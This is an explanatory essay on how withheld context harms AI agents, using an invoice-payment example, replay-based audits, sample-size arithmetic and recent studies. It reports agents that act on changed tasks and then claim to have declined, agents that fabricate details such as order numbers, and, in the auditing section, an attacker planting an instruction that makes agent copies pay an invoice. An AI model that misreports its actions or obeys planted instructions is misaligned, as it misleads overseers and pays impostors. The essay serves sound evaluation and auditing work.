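A withheld fact does not always cause harm.

| Outcome | In the invoice system | What the company sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does not need the fact | It pays a genuine invoice | A correct payment |
| The agent asks for it | It asks whether anyone has recently impersonated a supplier | A question |
| The agent declines to act | It holds the invoice and explains why | A delay |
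| The agent proceeds wrongly without a sign | It pays the impostor | A payment that looks routine |

Only the last outcome is information starvation. Questions and delays cost something too, but the company can trace them back to the boundary.

An agent can also act while stating its doubts. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, counts an answer as abstaining if it expresses enough uncertainty. But it covers only answers, and recording a doubt in the payment notes does not reverse a payment. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behaviour, separates agents that flag an assumption from agents that treat it as established, though a flag helps only if somebody reads it in time.

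*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. An agent could properly complete one task in each pair, while the other contained a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that meant it should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the completable tasks and 59.1% of the changed ones. On the changed tasks, they carried on without objection in 19.7% of runs, took no critical action but did not say they were declining in 17.8%, and acted but then claimed to have declined in 2.6%. The last type of failure is the most dangerous because the agent's report leads the company to believe that it did not act.

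In many of these tasks, the agent had a clue that something was wrong. In tasks where the clue appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. A withheld fraud warning leaves no clue, so agents presumably stop even less often in that situation.

Agents may keep acting even when information is obviously missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) replaced the description of a half-finished task with "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask questions. GPT-5.6-Sol took another action in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when it had to choose an object or destination. A subagent that takes over a partly processed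 invoice also has an obvious next step.

When GPT-5.6-Sol acted, it acknowledged the missing task less than 3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged it more than 90% of the time and acted anyway. A company could search its agents' written reasoning for such acknowledgments, but it would find few from a model like GPT-5.6-Sol, which writes very short explanations.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found a similar gap in question answering between noticing that information is missing and abstaining. The models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary premise. After ordinary training on such questions, one model noticed the problem 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time. Gu and colleagues then trained models to write down whether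 a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. This nearly closed the gap, but it can't help a model that doesn't notice the missing premise.

### Restoring the context

The most direct test is to rerun past decisions with the missing information added, as suggested earlier for the fraud file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a transcript can't establish why an agent failed, because a reader can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They would rerun the agent from the same point with only the suspected part of its history changed. A company can test a context boundary in the same way:

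1. Choose past tasks at random, including ones that seemed to go well, and decide how to measure success before running anything.
2. Rebuild the agent's situation just before each decision, including its context, the databases and the date. Leave out anything the company learned later.
3. Work in an isolated copy, where the payment tool records an order but moves no money.
4. Let the agent decide again with its original context.
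5. Return to the same point, add the withheld information and let it decide.
6. Return once more and add unrelated text of the same length and format instead.
7. Compare the three sets of decisions with what turned out to be right.

The fourth step is needed even though the company already knows what the agent did, because a model can decide differently on a second try. Without this step, the company would credit the restored document with a recovery that happened by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this in a test where models try to repair another agent's failed run by changing one action. It measures how often the agent succeeds after the change, then subtracts how often it succeeds after a replay of its original action. It also discards failures from which the agent often recovers unaided. In the remaining failures, the agent recovered unaided 3.5% of the time.

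The sixth step is needed because adding or removing a document also changes how much the agent has to read. In one life-science test, deleting a dossier of evidence raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6%. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) treats that result as uninterpretable because the deletion also changed the prompt's length and format.

Rebuilding the situation exactly can be difficult. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 reruns matched the record, and 68 did when they reset the random number generator before every step. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in the expiry times of login tokens. When they compared only the final databases and test results, 66 reruns matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

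Copies can also match one another and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states several times each. The copies of each state always matched, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and including it removed every difference. The company should therefore check its copies against the original run. The experiment did not involve a language model, and the final scores never differed, so it does not show how much such errors would affect an agent's decisions.

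Restoring a fact just before the decision can also understate its value, because an agent that had known about the impostor from the start might have checked the supplier's website or asked for a second document. To measure that effect, the company has to restart the task earlier, in a simulation that can return results for tool calls the original agent never made.

### How many tasks to replay

If different tasks go into the two arms of the test, the number needed in each arm is approximately

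n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the withheld information. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To tell 80% success from 70%, the company needs 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 tasks per arm. To tell 80% from 75%, it needs about 1,090.

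Running the same tasks both ways reduces the number. Let b be the share of tasks that the agent gets right only with the information, and c the share it gets right only without it. Then

n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

If b is 15% and c is 5%, the difference is again 10 points, but about 150 tasks are enough. Fewer are needed because many tasks turn out the same both ways. If two runs of the same task were no more alike than runs of two different tasks, b would be 24% and c would be 14%, and the formula would again give 290 tasks.

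Small samples are especially unreliable when a company compares many things at once. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. The best model raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A company that tests 13 documents on 62 invoices should expect similar trouble ranking the documents.

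Rare events need a different sample. If 1% of invoices are fraudulent, 150 random ones will include one or two frauds. The company should sample fraudulent and genuine invoices separately, then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose that restoring a fraud warning cuts the share of fraudulent invoices the agent pays from 40% to 10%, but raises the share of genuine ones it holds from 4% to 6%. With the same payoffs as before, the change is worth

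0.01 × 0.30 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.10

per invoice, even though the share of correct decisions falls by 1.7 points.

### Missing information or poor reasoning

If giving the agent a withheld fact corrects its wrong decisions more often than giving it unrelated text does, the restriction at least partly caused the failures. If the decisions stay wrong, the agent may have reasoned badly, or it may still lack other information.

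The company should first check whether the fact the agent needed was already in its context. *ACCORD* (2026) calls a failure "overlooked" if the agent had the information and did not use it, and "incomplete" if it never obtained the information. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) distinguishes more finely between missing, degraded, buried and polluted information. A boundary can remove a fact or degrade it into a vague summary. If the fact is buried in a long context, the boundary is not the cause, and opening it could bury the fact deeper.

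An agent that says it lacks information may already have the information it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces evidence through an automated fact-checker on 293 claims. When given small collections in which the evidence was easy to find, the fact-checker wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15, and the system's checking rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

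One claim was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence that contradicted the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered the verdict "supported". The checking rules then changed this to "not enough information" because they found no supporting passage. Giving this system more documents would not have fixed the error. But missing evidence was unusually rare because the document collections were small. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

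The company can also give an expert, or a stronger model, exactly the information the agent had. If the expert reliably reaches the right decision, the information was sufficient and the agent reasoned badly. If the expert succeeds only after the company restores the withheld information, the agent needed it too.

Restoring items one at a time can miss the cause, because some items matter only in combination, like the two coins. So the company should start by restoring all the withheld items at once. If the agent's decisions improve, the company can remove groups of items to find which ones made the difference. If they don't improve, it should still try a smaller selection, since the full set may contain enough irrelevant material to distract the agent.

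Canale and Soulis mention an earlier method that uses Shapley values to divide credit among interacting steps. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the items could be added. If two account numbers are worth nothing separately and 9 together, each has a value of 4.5. Two files that contain the same warning also have a value of 4.5 each if having either or both is worth 9. The agent needs both numbers but only one of the files, so the company has to look at the results for each combination as well as the averages.

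### Indirect signals

Replays are expensive, so a company must decide which boundaries to test first. Several signs in its ordinary records can help, though each can have causes other than missing information.

Refused access requests are the most specific sign that an agent lacks information, particularly when it asks for the same thing repeatedly in different words. They can also mean that an attacker has taken control of the agent and is looking for secrets. A single unanswered request also deserves attention. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, one agent noticed on day 10 that two appointments overlapped and tried to ask about them, but the contact was unavailable. It never asked again, although the deadline was day 22. Missing or unassembled information was the most common problem among failures in that test, at 30.2%.

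An agent that has no way to request information leaves no record of refused requests, so the company also has to check the agents' work. If one agent records an order as delivered and another records it as outstanding, at least one of them probably lacks information the other has seen. If two agents investigate the same delivery, they may not know about each other's work. These comparisons matter because a damaged message can still look normal. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes faults that leave a message usable but change the information it passes to the next agent.

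Invented details are another sign that an agent lacks information. An agent without an order number may make up a plausible one, and software can check whether each number in its output appears in its context. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) records weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence in 567 runs. In 300, agents ignored a relevant result or failed to share it with the agents that needed it. These counts are based on what happened in the transcripts, so they can't show how many of the fabrications resulted from missing information.

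An agent's stated confidence may be an unreliable sign of missing information, because it can stay almost the same when evidence is removed. The company can test its own agent by removing a document that the agent normally has and checking whether its confidence falls. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the number of video frames from 18 to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6%. Across the conditions in *Identity or Evidence?*, accuracy varied by 63 points, while average confidence varied by only 12.

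A model's confidence can fall when information is missing, as it did in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), though it did not respond properly to conflicting evidence there. Training a separate estimator can also help. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) presents one whose confidence tracked changes in the success rate more closely than the alternatives did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But all these tests removed evidence that the model would normally expect, whereas an agent that has never seen a fraud file has no reason to become less confident without one.

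### Judging whether a context is sufficient

A second model can judge whether an agent has enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The best model tested classified 115 examples with 93% accuracy. When the context was insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, through general knowledge, inference or luck. Blocking every answer whose context the classifier labelled insufficient would therefore have blocked many correct ones.

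The 93% accuracy did not carry over to harder material. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) tested the same kind of classifier on 11 datasets and found accuracies from 59% to 88%. Judgements could also vary between runs. For example, one passage reported that Metallica's 2004 earnings had risen to $43.1 million thanks to a tour. When asked whether the passage showed how much the band had earned from the tour, a model answered yes on one run and no on another.

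Jain and Garimella ask a small model five times what information is missing, pick the most representative answer, and have a larger model check whether that information is really absent. Their method was more accurate on nine of the datasets, but on one of the others accuracy fell from 78% to 58%.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when the problem is uncommon. If 5% of decisions lack necessary information, and the classifier correctly labels 93% of those decisions and 93% of the rest, only 41% of its alarms are genuine. If it correctly labels 80% of each, 17% of its alarms are genuine. Such a classifier may still be useful for choosing which tasks to replay, but not for stopping payments automatically.

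A more basic problem is that Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. An invoice that matches its purchase order and the supplier's registered account plausibly supports the answer "pay". A classifier that reads only those documents can correctly label the context sufficient even though the fraud file, which it wasn't given, shows that the supplier's email account has been hijacked.

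### When a group has shared enough

A related problem for a group of agents is knowing when to stop discussing and decide. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for tasks such as those in HiddenBench, where each agent holds part of the answer. After every message, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The controller then estimates how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it added and how long the discussion has run.

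It also computes a warning score for premature agreement:

warning = p × (1 − g)

Here p is the probability the group gives its favourite option, and g is the amount of new evidence in the last message, from 0 to 1. The warning applies only early in the discussion, when p is above 0.7 and g is below 0.3. A group that is 90% sure after a message with g = 0.1 gets a score of 0.81. The controller can then have an agent challenge the favourite, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or it can call on the agent that has spoken least.

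Across 12 models, the version with fixed rules reached 83% accuracy on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. Agents given all the facts without discussion averaged about 70%. A version that considered only uncertainty and disagreement had the shortest discussions and the lowest accuracy, because neither shows whether anyone has contributed new evidence. Agreement among agents is therefore a poor sign that they have shared enough information.

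Babu and colleagues also prove a narrow statistical guarantee. In a given round, the controller's proposed step will usually score close to the best available step on the controller's own formula. The guarantee does not cover the whole discussion or the correctness of the final answer. On a second benchmark, about planning group travel, the best version was still wrong on about a third of tasks. The method also relies on a transcript that all the agents can read. If a company filters the messages, the controller can't detect whether the decisive fact is missing.

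### Who may run the test

An auditor needs both an agent's records and the information behind the boundary to restore the agent's context. This access lets the auditor find mistakes that nobody else can see. It also makes the auditor a more valuable target than any of the agents, because it combines what the boundary was there to keep apart. The agent copies used in the replays may also read strangers' emails alongside the fraud file, the combination the company wanted to avoid.

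The company can run the replays on a closed system that can't send messages out, delete the copies afterwards and release only totals, such as "21 of 150 decisions changed". It can also limit the auditor's access to a few days at a time and have someone else choose the sample.

Each of these measures has limits. Totals can reveal secrets if the person requesting a test also chooses the cases. Testing only one supplier's invoices would show whether restoring the fraud file changes how the agent treats that supplier, which would suggest whether the file names it. Comparing two large samples that differ only in that supplier's invoices would reveal the same thing, so the company has to limit repeated tests as well as small ones. An attacker might also corrupt the result without stealing anything, by planting an instruction that makes every copy of the agent pay the invoice and so hides the effect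 of the fraud warning.

The risk may still be acceptable. If a leak of the fraud file would cost 5,000 and each replay adds a 0.01% chance of one, 150 replays have an expected cost of about 75. Removing a boundary that costs 0.10 per invoice would recover that after 750 invoices, ignoring any new risk from giving the agent the warning. Replays are harder to justify if most audits find nothing wrong.

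Watching the agents live would catch mistakes sooner, but it takes a different skill. Canale and Soulis tested five models as supervisors that could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards and the worst at preventing them, scoring 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor on the same runs. A model that audits well may therefore be a poor choice for approving payments.

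An auditor also can't restore a document without knowing that it exists. The company could list what each boundary withholds, but even the titles of some files may be secret. In that case, the team that holds the files can run the replays itself. The fraud team, for example, could copy 150 invoice tasks, replay them on its own machines and report only the total, so that no single auditor has access to everything. But the team would be judging its own boundary, and like the security manager who answers only for leaks, it has a reason to conclude that the boundary does no harm.
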